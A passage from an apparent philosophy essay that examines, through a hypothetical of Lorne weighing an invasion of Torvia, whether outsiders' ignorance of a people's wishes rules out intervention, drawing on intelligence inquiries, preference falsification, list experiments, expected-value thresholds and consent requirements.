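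The three inquiries do not show how often outsiders are wrong, as Devlin and Jervis themselves pointed out. Governments rarely investigate anything but failures to foresee trouble, so nobody knows how many regimes survived when the CIA expected them to fall, or how often its analysts read a country correctly. Even in Iran they were right about the army, which stayed loyal to the Shah until very late. But the inquiries give Lorne's cabinet reason to be nervous, because they show that rich and powerful governments can be badly wrong about a people after years of close involvement.

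### Why local knowledge goes unused

Séverine Autesserre, a political scientist who had earlier worked for aid organizations in several war zones, spent years studying the foreign diplomats, UN staff, peacekeepers and aid workers who try to build peace after conflicts. She studied them mostly in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Her book *Peaceland* draws on more than 600 interviews, according to a review in the development magazine D+C. Most of their work is not coercive, so it is not intervention in the strict sense, but they have more time and reason to learn about a country than an invading army does.

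Few of them knew much about it when they arrived. In the chapter *The Politics of Knowledge* (2014), Autesserre describes a 2011 UN advertisement for a consultant to analyze Congo's conflicts. The consultant would have six weeks to research and write fifty pages on a country the size of Western Europe. Candidates needed a master's degree, French and ten years of managing peacebuilding programs. Knowledge of Congo "and/or of countries in transition" would be "a plus".

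She explained the pattern in a 2014 Carnegie Council talk, *Peaceland*. Organizations reward what she calls thematic expertise, such as knowing how to run an election or disarm a militia, and promote people who have served in many countries. Those who stay too long in one place get a reputation for "going native" and lose credibility. Peace Science Digest's *Local Knowledge Disparaged in Peacebuilding* summarizes research by Goetze (2019) that found the same bias in UN careers, which reward skills like business management over local knowledge.

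Michel Losembe, a Congolese businessman of mixed ancestry, felt that foreign peacebuilders talked down to him. To test this, he said at one meeting that he was from Puerto Rico. Autesserre, who interviewed him, reports in *Constructing Knowledge of the Host Country* (2014) that the foreigners now listened to his ideas with interest and respect. This is one man's impression of one meeting, but if he was right, they were ignoring what he knew about Congo because he was Congolese.

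Foreigners who lack detailed knowledge fall back on simple stories. Autesserre found that three of them dominated discussion of Congo in 2010 and 2011: that the trade in minerals caused the violence, that the sexual abuse of women and girls was its main consequence, and that rebuilding the state was the solution. She argues that these stories did damage because the focus on minerals drew attention away from other causes, the focus on sexual abuse taught armed groups that it gave them bargaining power, and strengthening the state made the army better able to abuse people.

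Autesserre found that recipients of foreign programs rarely reject them because the values behind them are alien. Her interviewees mostly objected that nobody had asked them. In one of her examples, a village that has five schools and needs a hospital gets a sixth school, which the villagers then strip for building materials. She guesses that real clashes of values make up only a few percent of the conflicts between peacebuilders and local people, but admits that she has no statistics. If she is right, much of outsiders' ignorance is fairly easy to fix. A sensible visitor could have found out about the five schools in an afternoon. It is less clear that the same visitor could find out what the villagers think of their president.

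Autesserre's first draft ended by recommending non-intervention. After presenting it to peacebuilders and local people, she concluded instead that outsiders had much to offer, including money, experience of similar conflicts and some distance from the fighting. She now recommends hiring more people who know the country, much as Mill did for India.

She also warned her audience against romanticizing local knowledge. There are many local knowledges, she said, and they conflict. A man who presents himself as a local expert may want the project in a particular village because his brother lives there.

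### Do members know their own society?

In May 1978 the Shah was as puzzled by the protests as the Americans were, even though he spoke the language, commanded the police and had been on the throne for decades. "Either we are doing something wrong", he said, or else the protesters were all crazy, and there were so many of them. Devlin and Jervis print the remark at the front of their study, next to an 1892 dispatch in which a British envoy reported that mullahs could lead a successful protest only because Persians were generally discontented. A good informant had explained this to the envoy, who understood that protest better than the Shah understood those of 1978.

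Other Iranians did not do much better. The embassy complained that people inside and outside the government kept telling it Khomeini's followers were mostly secret communists or Marxists. Jabar Naimee, an Afghan who had governed four provinces, admitted to SIGAR that in most districts he and his colleagues never learned what was really troubling people.

Both examples concern educated people in or near government, and they suggest that nationality alone does not make someone an insider. A minister whose family has lived in the Torvian capital for five generations may never have spent a night in the upper valleys, and a Lornish cattle dealer who goes there every spring might well know more than the minister about what people there think of the council of elders. Mill wrote that a native knows "as it were by instinct" what foreigners learn slowly, but he can hardly have meant that every native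 knows every other.

The work of the economist Timur Kuran gives a more general reason for doubt. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) starts from the observation that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a political view other than one's own because of social or official pressure. Most people find it unpleasant to lie about what they think, but protesting also has drawbacks, which shrink as more people protest. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* explains clearly how these two pressures produce what Kuran calls a revolutionary threshold, the size the opposition must reach before a person finds joining it easier than continuing to pretend.

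Suppose ten Torvians live around a village square, and each has a threshold, the number of other people who must already be protesting before he or she will come out. In ascending order the thresholds are:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The person with a threshold of 0 is a retired schoolteacher who will protest even if nobody else does. Everyone else needs to see at least two protesters before joining, so she stands in the square alone, and the Lornish consul reports that the village is calm apart from one eccentric.

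Then the police beat the baker's brother. The baker had a threshold of 2, and it falls to 1. Nobody else changes at all:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The baker now joins the schoolteacher. Two people are enough to bring out the next person, three are enough for the one after that, and so on until all ten are in the square.

A survey would hardly have distinguished the two villages, since the average threshold was 4.6 before the beating and 4.5 after it. The average can even mislead. If the schoolteacher had a threshold of 0 and all nine of her neighbors had a threshold of 2, the average would be only 1.8, and people would be far readier to revolt than in either village above, but she would still be standing there alone. The outcome depends on whether there is a gap in the sequence of thresholds, and nobody in the village can see the gaps. Each person knows at most his or her own threshold,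 and perhaps not even that until the moment comes.

Kuran applied the idea to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never* (1991). The revolutions of 1989 surprised Eastern Europe's leaders, the people who took part and foreign observers. By hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans "misled everyone, including themselves", about whether an uprising could succeed. If that is right, Walzer's warning that quiet streets do not show consent applies to the people themselves as much as to foreign diplomats. Kuran's account also counts against Mill's test, because one person's change of mind may be enough to set off an uprising among a people that has not yet risen.

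The model is hard to confirm in a particular case because nobody records people's thresholds before a revolution. A rival explanation is that people change their minds quickly. Devlin and Jervis thought the oil boom might really have changed conditions in Iran, in which case earlier confidence in the Shah had been partly justified. Researchers have at least checked that the mechanism works when spelled out in detail. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) simulated Kuran's theory on a computer to find which conditions make such cascades more likely, on the understanding that they are possible but rare.

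### Counting people who will not say what they think

A pollster can use a list experiment to measure views that people would hide if asked directly. Suppose a Torvian pollster picks two groups of a thousand people at random. She gives the first group three harmless statements, such as "I have been abroad", and asks each person how many are true of them, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.4. The second group gets the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the general". Someone in this group who answers "two" does not reveal whether he supports the general. The second group's average is 2.0. Because she chose the groups at random, the extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, apart from chance, so about 60 percent of Torvians support the general.

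Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used this method in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). In early 2015, they asked Russians how many political leaders on a list they supported. The list included Vladimir Putin for only some respondents. They estimated his support at about 80 percent, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. They concluded that his ratings were largely genuine, so an outsider who had assumed that Russians were merely afraid to criticize him would have been wrong.

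In China the gap was much larger. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), found that more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression kept about 40 percent of citizens from joining protests against the regime. An earlier online survey by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found gaps of roughly 25 points on several measures of support for the regime.

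| Country and study | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, early 2015 (Frye and colleagues) | high 80s | about 80% |
| China (Carter, Carter and Schick) | over 90% | 50–70% |

These figures are less exact than they look. Carter and her coauthors treat their own estimate as an upper bound, because some people may not trust even a list to protect them. Someone for whom all four statements are true cannot say so without revealing his view of the general. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because people given a longer list may undercount whatever is on it, which makes a leader look less popular than he is. Frye and colleagues tested for this in 2015 with lists of people whom nobody had any reason to lie about, and found signs of a small effect. In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023), they found larger gaps between direct and indirect answers but warned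 that undercounting might account for much of the difference. I would trust the Chinese results as evidence that a substantial number of people hide their opposition, but not to settle whether the party has the support of 55 or 75 percent.

Surveys can also measure how well people know one another. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The great majority privately said yes, but most underestimated how many of the other men in the study agreed. Telling some of the men the true figure made them more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Most of these men had misjudged their peers' views despite living in the society all their lives, while three economists learned those views through a survey.

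### What is left of the insider's advantage

Insiders clearly know some things better than outsiders do. The people of Marjah knew why they avoided the new courts, and Autesserre's villagers knew that they had enough schools. Outsiders usually have to ask to learn such things. Mill's claim that ordinary people understand their own circumstances better than anyone else does still looks sound when applied to their own lives and the people around them.

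Insiders are less well placed to judge how many people in a whole country accept their government. A woman in Chengdu knows what she thinks of the party and what a few trusted friends say in private. She has no such access to the hundreds of millions of Chinese she will never meet, and most of the other people she hears from say only what they consider safe. A foreign professor can learn more about this from a well-designed anonymous survey than the woman has learned from a lifetime in the country. Yet Walzer thinks foreigners can form no concrete judgments about this very fact, the fit between government and people.

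His defenders could reply that foreigners may still know too little, even if Torvians know no more. That is true. But suppose nobody, Torvian or Lornish, can tell how many Torvians want the general gone. If that is enough to forbid Lorne to overthrow him, it should also forbid Torvian rebels to do so, since they too would be imposing a new government on people whose wishes they do not know. Few opponents of intervention accept this. Walzer himself holds that a tyrant's subjects may rebel even if most of their fellow citizens disagree. So the rebels' permission has to rest on something other than better information, perhaps that they will have to live with the result, or that the country is theirs to fight over. Either would be a value ground, and would apply even if Lorne were perfectly informed.

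Information can still explain the insiders' advantage, because a rebellion gathers it as it grows. In the village square, nobody had to know anybody else's threshold. Each person looked at the crowd and decided, and if several had been unwilling to come out, the crowd would have stopped growing. Lorne's army, by contrast, arrives at full strength however many Torvians would have marched. On this view, insiders have an advantage because a rebellion draws on what each of them knows, not because they understand the whole community beforehand.

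But the process is not very reliable either. The last villager, who waited for nine others, may be fond of the general and have come out only because staying home had begun to look dangerous. Preference falsification then favors the rebels, and the new government will have as much trouble as the old one finding out what he thinks.

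## Why should ignorance forbid intervention and not merely counsel caution?

If Lorne's cabinet accepts that it does not know whether Torvians want the general gone, it still has to decide what to do. The argument from ignorance leads to a ban only because of step 3, which forbids using force on the basis of facts that have not been established. Ignorance is ordinarily a reason to go slowly, ask more questions or try something less drastic, so turning it into a prohibition takes further argument.

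Walzer tells foreigners to presume that a government fits its community, but ignorance alone gives them no reason to prefer this presumption to its opposite. A cabinet that knows too little to conclude that the general's government lacks this fit also knows too little to conclude that it has it.

Foreigners act on the presumption of fit all the time. When Lorne signs a thirty-year mining treaty with the general, or lends him money that later Torvians will have to repay, it treats him as entitled to speak for them without having established that he is. Mill might have welcomed an end to Lorne's sales of riot gear to the general, but hardly anyone would give up treaties and loans with every government whose fit is in doubt. Step 3 mentions only force, so its defenders need to explain why it is worse to invade than to trade on the basis of a guess about fit.

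### What exactly is unknown?

Some critics thought Walzer had exaggerated outsiders' ignorance. Luban (1980), in *The Romance of the Nation State*, granted that outsiders who know too little to judge a state's fit with its people should give it the benefit of the doubt. He asked, "But why presume we are ignorant?" in a passage quoted in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States* (Mueller, 2006). Luban pointed to experts, travelers, expatriates, scholars and spies, and was baffled that Walzer did not mention them even to dismiss them. After Iran and Afghanistan, Luban's confidence in the experts and spies looks too high.

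Luban also thought that ordinary oppression leaves plain evidence. He described a medium-sized dictatorship that each year executes a few score people, tortures a few hundred and imprisons a few thousand for their politics, while millions of others watch what they say. If the government and the people are united, he asked, why are the jails full? But full jails show only that a government has opponents, not how many. Vladimir Putin's government jailed some of his critics when the list experiments suggested that his popularity was largely genuine. The Torvian general could likewise be popular even though the country has two thousand prisoners.

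But Luban did not need to show that most people opposed the government. He thought the unified nation was a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. Torvia contains eleven old families, many farmers and two thousand prisoners, and the government may suit the families very well and the prisoners not at all. If so, there may be no single answer to whether it fits "the Torvians", and a foreigner's inability to give one would not be due to ignorance.

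Luban looked instead at what he called socially basic rights, which people need to enjoy any others. They include security from killing and torture, and access to food, clean water and shelter. He thought violations of these rights could justify a war if the war's costs were not out of proportion to its benefits. Foreigners can find out whether the police torture prisoners much more easily than they can measure fit, so ignorance would seldom rule out intervention. One could still deny that torture on the Torvian scale justifies a war, but that would be a disagreement about values. As Mueller points out, Walzer could also drop the argument from ignorance and defend his presumption purely as a form of respect.

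Charles Beitz had trouble working out what Walzer meant by "fit". In the notes to *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, he observes that Walzer introduces it as something foreigners must presume, then uses it as the standard of a government's legitimacy, and later says that even an "objectively illegitimate" state can have it. Beitz admits that he may have misread Walzer, but the ambiguity affects how ignorant Lorne is. If fit has to be democratic, the cabinet can see that Torvia lacks it, because the general holds no elections. The cabinet can see almost as easily that Torvia has fit if any settled relationship between rulers and ruled will do, since the general has governed for twenty years. Ignorance is a serious obstacle only if fit means something in between, such as whether most Torvians regard the government as their own, which is probably close to what Walzer has in mind.

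### When one mistake is worse than the other

A cabinet that has no idea whether a people would welcome its army still has a reason to prefer one policy if one mistake is worse than the other. The symmetry objection assumes that it has none. Lorne could invade a people that does not want it, or stay at home when the people would have welcomed its army. If the first mistake is much worse, a cabinet that thinks the two equally likely should stay out.

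A simple calculation shows how much worse it has to be. Let *p* be the chance that Torvians would welcome the intervention, *B* the benefit if they would, and *H* the harm if they would not. Both are measured against staying out, so *B* already includes whatever the prisoners would go on suffering if Lorne did nothing. The expected gain from intervening is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

and this is greater than zero when

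*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose under ordinary oppression an unwelcome invasion would do four times as much harm as a welcome one would do good, so that *H* = 4 and *B* = 1. Lorne should then intervene only if *p* is above 4/5, or 0.8. Now suppose the general begins a massacre. Stopping it would do far more good, so *B* rises to 20 while *H* stays at 4. The threshold falls to 4/24, or about 0.17.

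How far evidence can raise *p* depends on how reliable it is. Suppose there are two hundred countries like Torvia, half of which would welcome an intervention. Lorne has a source that is right about 70 percent of the countries in each half. It will correctly report that seventy countries would welcome an intervention and mistakenly report the same of thirty others. So seventy of its hundred favorable reports are true, and a favorable report about Torvia raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.7. A source that is right 95 percent of the time would raise it to 0.95.

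| What Lorne has | *p* | Ordinary oppression (threshold 0.8) | Massacre (threshold about 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.5 | Stay out | Intervene |
| Favorable report, source right 70% of the time | 0.7 | Stay out | Intervene |
| Favorable report, source right 95% of the time | 0.95 | Intervene | Intervene |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If ignorance is the only reason for staying out, then good enough evidence or high enough stakes will overcome it. Several imperfect sources can together provide that evidence. If two sources are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their agreement raises *p* to about 0.84. Exiles who all read the same newsletter are not independent, however, so further reports from them may add very little to the first.

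One could defend a stricter ban by starting below even odds, on the ground that peoples rarely welcome foreign armies. If only one country in ten would welcome one, then *p* after a favorable report from the better source is only about 0.68, and Lorne should stay out after all. But that starting point is a claim to knowledge about how peoples behave. It needs evidence, as Mill's generalization about liberty did, and nobody can derive it from ignorance.

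The defender of a ban could instead say that the harm of an unwelcome invasion is much greater than 4. The ban would survive a favorable report from the 95 percent source only if *H* were at least nineteen times *B*. The harm might be that large if imposing a government on an unwilling people wrongs them beyond the deaths and the damage. But then the case for the ban would depend mostly on a judgment about how bad that wrong is.

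The calculation also treats Torvians as one person who either welcomes Lorne or does not, which is what Luban objected to. Suppose that a perfect survey shows 60 percent would welcome the army and 40 percent would hate it, and that the benefits and harms fall on the two groups in proportion. The expected result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4, which is −1. Lorne should stay out, even though it now knows everything the survey could measure.

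The philosopher Jordy Rocheleau has raised the same problem without the arithmetic. Rocheleau defends a position close to Walzer's, on which only national defense and the prevention of mass atrocities justify war between states. Han, in *Exploring a Role of Mini-Public in the Just War Theories*, proposed that interveners first consult a random sample of the people they mean to help. Rocheleau replied that a bare majority would probably not be enough to justify endangering everyone else, though requiring unanimity would be asking too much. More polling can't settle how much support, between a bare majority and unanimity, is enough.

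A refusal is evidence about *B*, but it also affects how much of *B* interveners may count. Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* that when people refuse rescue, interveners may no longer appeal to the good of saving them, while those people's rights against the risks of the rescue still count. On this view, a clear Torvian refusal removes the refusers' share of *B* from the calculation, however much good the cabinet believes intervention would do them.

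### The burden of proof

Criminal law also treats one mistake as worse than the other. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes *H* ten times *B*, so a jury should convict only if it is more than about 91 percent sure of guilt. Walzer's presumption likewise puts the burden of proof on the foreigner who wants to use force.

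The usual defense of this burden is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. If Lorne invades by mistake, its soldiers will have killed Torvians who wanted to be left alone, whereas if it stays out by mistake, the general will be the one imprisoning people. Many people find this difference important, though it may matter little to the prisoners. Lorne also can't undo an invasion, but if it waits, it can still invade next spring, when it may know more. Some of what happens in the meantime is irreversible too, though, and the harm from waiting grows quickly if the police start shooting people.

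The burden of proof is therefore partly an epistemic and partly a value ground for non-intervention. How sure Lorne must be depends on a moral judgment about killing and letting die, and whether it is that sure depends on what it knows. This is a better argument for staying out than ignorance alone, but it only supports a high standard of evidence, which somebody might meet.

If the burden of proof falls on whoever uses force, it should also fall on the general, who uses force every day. He has never shown that Torvians accept his rule, and under Walzer's presumption he does not have to prove it to foreigners. Walzer's critics Gerald Doppelt and Richard Wasserstrom complained that on his theory any state that controls its people counts as legitimate. Walzer answered that "in a sense, that is right", as far as foreigners are concerned.

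The general, however, controls much of the evidence. The more thoroughly he closes newspapers, forbids polls and listens to telephone calls, the harder it is to prove that Torvians want him gone. Courts sometimes deal with this problem by letting a jury assume that documents a party shredded would have hurt its case. By contrast, a rule that always gives silent countries the benefit of the doubt rewards governments for silencing people.

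According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan, a philosopher of international law, rejects the requirements of popular support and consent because people under a severe and determined tyranny face such great obstacles to expressing either. He also thinks foreigners may sometimes intervene to create conditions in which the oppressed can say whether they support a revolution or a foreign intervention. On this view, the foreigners' ignorance would be part of the case for intervening.

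For Torvia that seems to go too far, since Lorne would have to invade to find out whether Torvians wanted an invasion. Renzo objects that people who are temporarily unable to exercise a right still have it, and that others can still violate it. He thinks outsiders should consider how the community has governed itself in the past and how it would probably decide if it could. But Buchanan's argument shows that a cabinet should not treat Torvians' silence under a dictatorship as if they had been asked and refused.

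### Judges in their own cause

So far the cabinet has used the right numbers, but real cabinets have interests of their own. Suppose invading would give Lorne the use of a Torvian copper mine, which it values at 2, whether or not Torvians welcomed its army. If the cabinet counts the mine, invading looks worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.4 instead of 0.8.

The cabinet may also undercount the harm because other people would suffer most of it. Eggert (2018) reports that the interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo and Libya killed more than a thousand civilians, while the interveners had no casualties. If Lorne's ministers give Torvian deaths half the weight they should, and so treat *H* as 2, their threshold drops to about 0.67. They will then accept a report from the weaker source, which is right 70 percent of the time, as sufficient when it is not.

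The evidence can also be biased. Lorne's intelligence service knows which answer its ministers want. It might report a welcome in 95 percent of the countries that would give one, but also in 60 percent of those that would not. Although the service is right about most willing countries, a favorable report raises *p* only from 0.5 to about 0.61, because the ministers would probably have received one even if the country were unwilling. In his reply to Han, Rocheleau worried about bias in any polling that an intervener offers in support of its own war. He said a neutral body would be better but was unlikely to take on so difficult a job.

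This suspicion of states has a long history. Opinio Juris' *Intervention and Emerging Popular Sovereignty Norms* (2021) describes a period when most of the world's governments owed their existence more or less directly to a coup, an insurrection or a civil war. People commonly believed that a faction showed itself worthy to represent the country if it won without unlawful foreign help and then kept the acquiescence of most of the population. They attributed foreign involvement to geostrategic interest. They therefore insisted on non-intervention most strongly in civil wars, where foreign help might seem most needed.

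Bias, unlike ignorance alone, gives the defender of a ban a reason to prefer a fixed rule to a fresh calculation in each case. Suppose Lorne's ministers believe that their source is right 95 percent of the time, when it is really right only 70 percent of the time. They will invade whenever it reports that they would be welcome. In ten such invasions, seven will each do good worth 1 and three will each do harm worth 4, for a total of −5. Under a rule against invading, the total would be zero. The ministers would therefore do better to follow the rule than their own judgment, even though their only mistake is to trust the source too much.

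But the rule is useful only while the source is unreliable. If the source really were right 95 percent of the time, a hundred such invasions would do 95 units of good and 20 of harm, and following the rule would forfeit the net gain of 75 units.

Crystal Allen-Gunasekera, in the same symposium as Han, raised a related objection to Rocheleau. She said that many of his arguments show that it would be dangerous to adopt a permissive rule as international law, but that a moral principle can be true even if it would make a bad public rule. Rocheleau doubted that a morality of war has much value if it is not meant to guide action. He also accepted that his rules depend on present conditions in the world. If somebody could identify a class of interventions likely to advance basic rights with fairly little harm, he would have to accept it as a just cause for war, but he has not seen one.

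Learning more about Torvia would do little to reduce the bias created by the copper mine. A cabinet with perfect information could still invade for its own benefit and use the information to choose a good pretext. The objection from bias concerns Lorne's fitness to decide, so Lorne can't answer it by studying Torvians more closely.

### Knowing what to do

Even an honest cabinet that knew exactly what Torvians wanted might not know how to give it to them. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Humanitarian non-intervention*, the philosopher Bas van der Vossen opposes intervention partly because interveners usually lack the knowledge they would need to achieve their aims. He argues that these aims also often conflict, since keeping the peace and building a state require different things, and that democratic politics pulls governments toward whatever is easiest to sell to voters. Econlib's *Henderson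 on U.S. Intervention Abroad* makes a similar argument. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that central planners can't gather the information scattered across millions of minds, and adds that officials know even less about a foreign country than about their own.

This doubt is about means and belongs with the question of whether an intervention would work, but it is still an epistemic ground, and it can cancel much of the benefit of knowing the people better. Suppose Lorne is 95 percent sure of a welcome but thinks it has only an even chance of leaving a working government behind, and that a failed intervention does as much harm as an unwelcome one. The chance that things go well is then 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, far short of the 0.8 threshold. To reach it, Lorne would need to be about 84 percent sure that its plan would succeed.

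Van der Vossen thinks relying on intuition makes this worse. People overestimate their ability to bring about good outcomes and underestimate both the role of luck and how hard outsiders will resist them. He therefore recommends a presumption against intervening that clear exceptions can override.

He also argues that rich countries should open their borders to people fleeing violence and oppression. This policy fits the argument from ignorance better than invasion does. Lorne can admit Torvians without knowing what Torvians as a whole think of the general, because each of them can decide whether to come. A mistake would also do much less harm, since Torvians who like the general can stay where they are and Lorne can change its policy in a year if it turns out badly. Mueller's account of the political philosopher John Rawls suggests other cautious steps. Rawls would first criticize an oppressive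 government publicly, then refuse it economic assistance, and keep military force for grave cases. Each step has its own *B* and *H*, so a cabinet may know enough to issue visas even if it knows too little to invade.

### Why rebels may act on less

If everyone who uses force bears a burden of proof, that burden should restrain Torvian rebels too. Yet the common opinion is that rebels may act where foreigners may not, which Renzo calls the "Asymmetry View". This view applies only to ordinary oppression, since in an extreme emergency both may act.

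In *Insurrection and Intervention*, Ned Dobos looks for a justification of the difference. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he found Walzer's appeal to the community's right to define itself inadequate, but took other explanations more seriously. One is that people defending their own most basic rights may fight even with only a slight chance of success, whereas outsiders need better odds. Another concerns the harm the government does in response. If the general is likely to shell a village because someone has resisted him, a foreign army must count those deaths against its plan, while a Torvian defending her own life may not have to.

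These explanations show how the same uncertainty could forbid Lorne to act but leave Torvians free to do so. The baker whose brother is in prison can go into the square even if he knows that the odds are poor and knows no more about Torvia than the Lornish ambassador does. He is risking his own life for his own freedom, whereas Lorne would be gambling largely with other people's lives.

Rebellions also endanger people who never agreed to them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic argues that what matters is whether people are fighting for their own basic rights, so fellow citizens whose rights are not at stake should face the same limits as foreigners. Renzo goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a small vanguard usually begins a revolution and stands in much the same relation to the rest of the people as a foreign power does. On this view,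 forty officers planning a coup in the Torvian capital would need the same kind of evidence as Lorne that Torvians would accept the coup. This seems right for the officers, but less so for a crowd that grows as people choose to join it.

Dobos found another explanation in what a government owes its own citizens. Lorne's taxpayers and soldiers have entrusted their resources and lives to the state for certain purposes, and overthrowing a general abroad may not be one of them. Rebels who use only their own resources do not have this problem. Lorne's duties to its own soldiers would not change if it learned more about Torvians. Dobos (2011), in *Conclusion*, declined to give a general verdict on whether the asymmetry is defensible. According to the review, he maintained that any defense would have to appeal to prudence or to a government's duties to its own citizens, rather than to the complaint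 that interventions are imperialistic or paternalistic.

Rocheleau (2022) argues in *In Defense of Insurrection/Intervention Asymmetry* that wanting democracy can justify a revolution but not a foreign war. One of his reasons is that interveners have a limited ability to judge whether a democratic intervention is valid. Better evidence could weaken that reason, but he also argues that interventions cost a great deal, are unlikely to succeed, and affect the whole international system. Even if Lorne invades for good reasons and every Torvian welcomes it, the invasion may make it easier for another country to invade its own neighbor for bad reasons.

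In his reply to Han, Rocheleau added an argument for keeping the threshold at atrocity. He thinks it is so hard to discover whether people would welcome an intervention that interveners should wait for circumstances that give "objective plausibility to claims of subjective support". In the earlier calculation, a massacre both lowers the threshold, because stopping it does so much good, and raises *p*, because the victims almost certainly want it to stop. Ordinary oppression does neither to the same degree. But this argument treats atrocity as a sign of what people want, so it would lose its force if Lorne had another sign that was just as reliable. Rocheleau's worries about the losses an intervention would cause and whether it would succeed would remain.

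Doppelt doubted that foreigners can learn what Torvians want by seeing who wins a rebellion. If the outcome reflects only the balance of military strength inside the country, he wrote, there is no more reason to call it self-determination than to deny that name to an outcome in which foreign troops played some part. Walzer answered that armies and police forces depend on some support in society. He conceded that irrelevant factors affect the result of any civil war, but thought foreign troops more irrelevant than any local factor, because their strength depends entirely on the history and loyalties of another country.

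This answer is fair up to a point, since a rebel victory is poor evidence of what Torvians want but still better than a Lornish victory, which is hardly evidence at all. The answer works less well if the general bought his artillery with Lornish loans. Some of his strength then also comes from abroad, so his survival is weaker evidence that Torvians support him.

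## Can outsiders find out whether a people wants their help?

Lorne's cabinet could try to ask Torvians what they want instead of guessing from the course of a rebellion. Several philosophers think it must. They add a consent requirement to the usual conditions for a just war, which permits an intervention only if the people subjected to it agree, or at least do not refuse. Parry describes two ways to defend this requirement. One is that a political community may have a right to decide for itself. The other is that each person in it may have a right not to be exposed to danger without permission. The second defence would still apply if Torvia were too divided to count as a single community.

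If the requirement is right, Lorne has to know something that the general has spent twenty years preventing anyone from finding out.

### Hearing an answer and trusting it

People who can freely debate foreign help and vote on it probably don't need any. In Torvia, a man who tells a stranger on the telephone that he would welcome the Lornish army is confessing to treason, and he can't know who the stranger is. Parry calls this the communication problem. It is worst in a massacre, which may be over before anyone can ask the victims what they want. Some could not answer anyway because, as the philosopher Cécile Fabre points out, the victims are often very young children. Ordinary oppression lasts longer, so Lorne has more time to find out what Torvians want.

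The validity problem is that an answer may not count even if it gets through. A patient's yes or no loses its usual force if somebody has lied to her or threatened her. A Torvian may similarly reject an invasion because he read in the ministry's newspaper that the prisons hold forty people, when they hold two thousand. Rebels may also frighten their neighbors into asking for an army. The hardest cases involve people who have absorbed an ideology and believe because of it that they deserve no better. Parry imagines North Koreans who refuse rescue because they believe that the Kim family rules by divine right. He doubts that such a refusal could make rescue wrong. He accepts that it is disrespectful to tell oppressed people that they are not competent to decide, but he adds that it may be even more disrespectful to leave them to suffer because of a belief their oppressors gave them.

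A government that wants a war could misuse the validity problem. If it may dismiss answers as the product of propaganda, it can dismiss every refusal it receives. It should at least examine favorable answers just as closely, because those can also rest on misinformation. An exile who favors intervention, for example, may expect the fighting to last only a week because Lornish radio said so.

### Asking a sample, or asking somebody else

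The obvious remedy is to question a representative sample of Torvians in secret. Han proposes something more ambitious, a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people discuss the question in depth before giving their views. Han would hold one poll in the country facing intervention and another in the country proposing it. The discussion should make the results more valid, because Torvians could learn how many prisoners there are and hear what bombing does to a city. Organizers might have to bring participants across the border or find a way around poor internet access, and Han thinks interveners should pay for this. Han also sees some advantage in the difficulty, since it would make wars rarer and give diplomats more time.

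Rocheleau doubts that most interveners could collect good data from such places. He adds that people would have to judge a particular plan, including its methods and likely effects, because agreeing to intervention in general would not be enough. Pollsters are unlikely to explain those details well in an opinion poll.

The two obstacles are also hard to overcome together. The police can easily find two hundred Torvians who spend a weekend discussing an invasion. If Lorne flies them abroad for safety, they will see things their neighbors have not, and some will not want to go home. An anonymous survey is much safer for participants, but they learn very little from it.

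Lorne could instead consult proxies, people whose views stand in for the population's. Emigrants are easy to reach and can speak freely, but they would not be exposed to the bombing. Political disagreement is also one reason people emigrate, and Parry, writing before the 2026 war, cited the Iranian and Cuban communities in the United States as diasporas whose opinions often differ from those of people at home.

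Another possible proxy is people who have lived through similar abuses and a foreign intervention in another country. The International Committee of the Red Cross surveyed people in twelve war-torn countries for its *People on War* project, and the United Nations surveyed Liberians about its peacekeeping mission there. Such people know what living with foreign soldiers in the street is like, which few Torvians do. But they know nothing about the council of elders, and no survey can reach the people an intervention killed.

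### Silence, old promises and educated guesses

When an unconscious patient needs blood to survive, doctors give it without permission unless they know the patient has refused it. Parry considers a similar rule for intervention, under which Lorne could act unless Torvians had explicitly and validly refused.

This rule is only for deciding what to do without evidence. Silence still isn't evidence, because if the police prevent everyone from speaking, Lorne will hear nothing whether 60 percent of Torvians want its army or 10 percent do. The hospital has good reasons for its version of the rule, since nearly everybody wants to live and transfusions seldom kill. Lorne can't say anything comparable about invasions. Parry finds the lenient rule most plausible when the abuses are extreme, the risk to the population is small and the intervener means only to stop the immediate harm. He thinks explicit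 consent may be needed for a risky intervention against lesser abuses, followed by a long occupation and new institutions, which is what Lorne plans for Torvia.

The word "validly" is also a problem. The general is happy for people to denounce Lorne, so a denunciation proves little, and the cabinet can dismiss it as coerced. There may then be nothing a Torvian could safely say that would count as a refusal.

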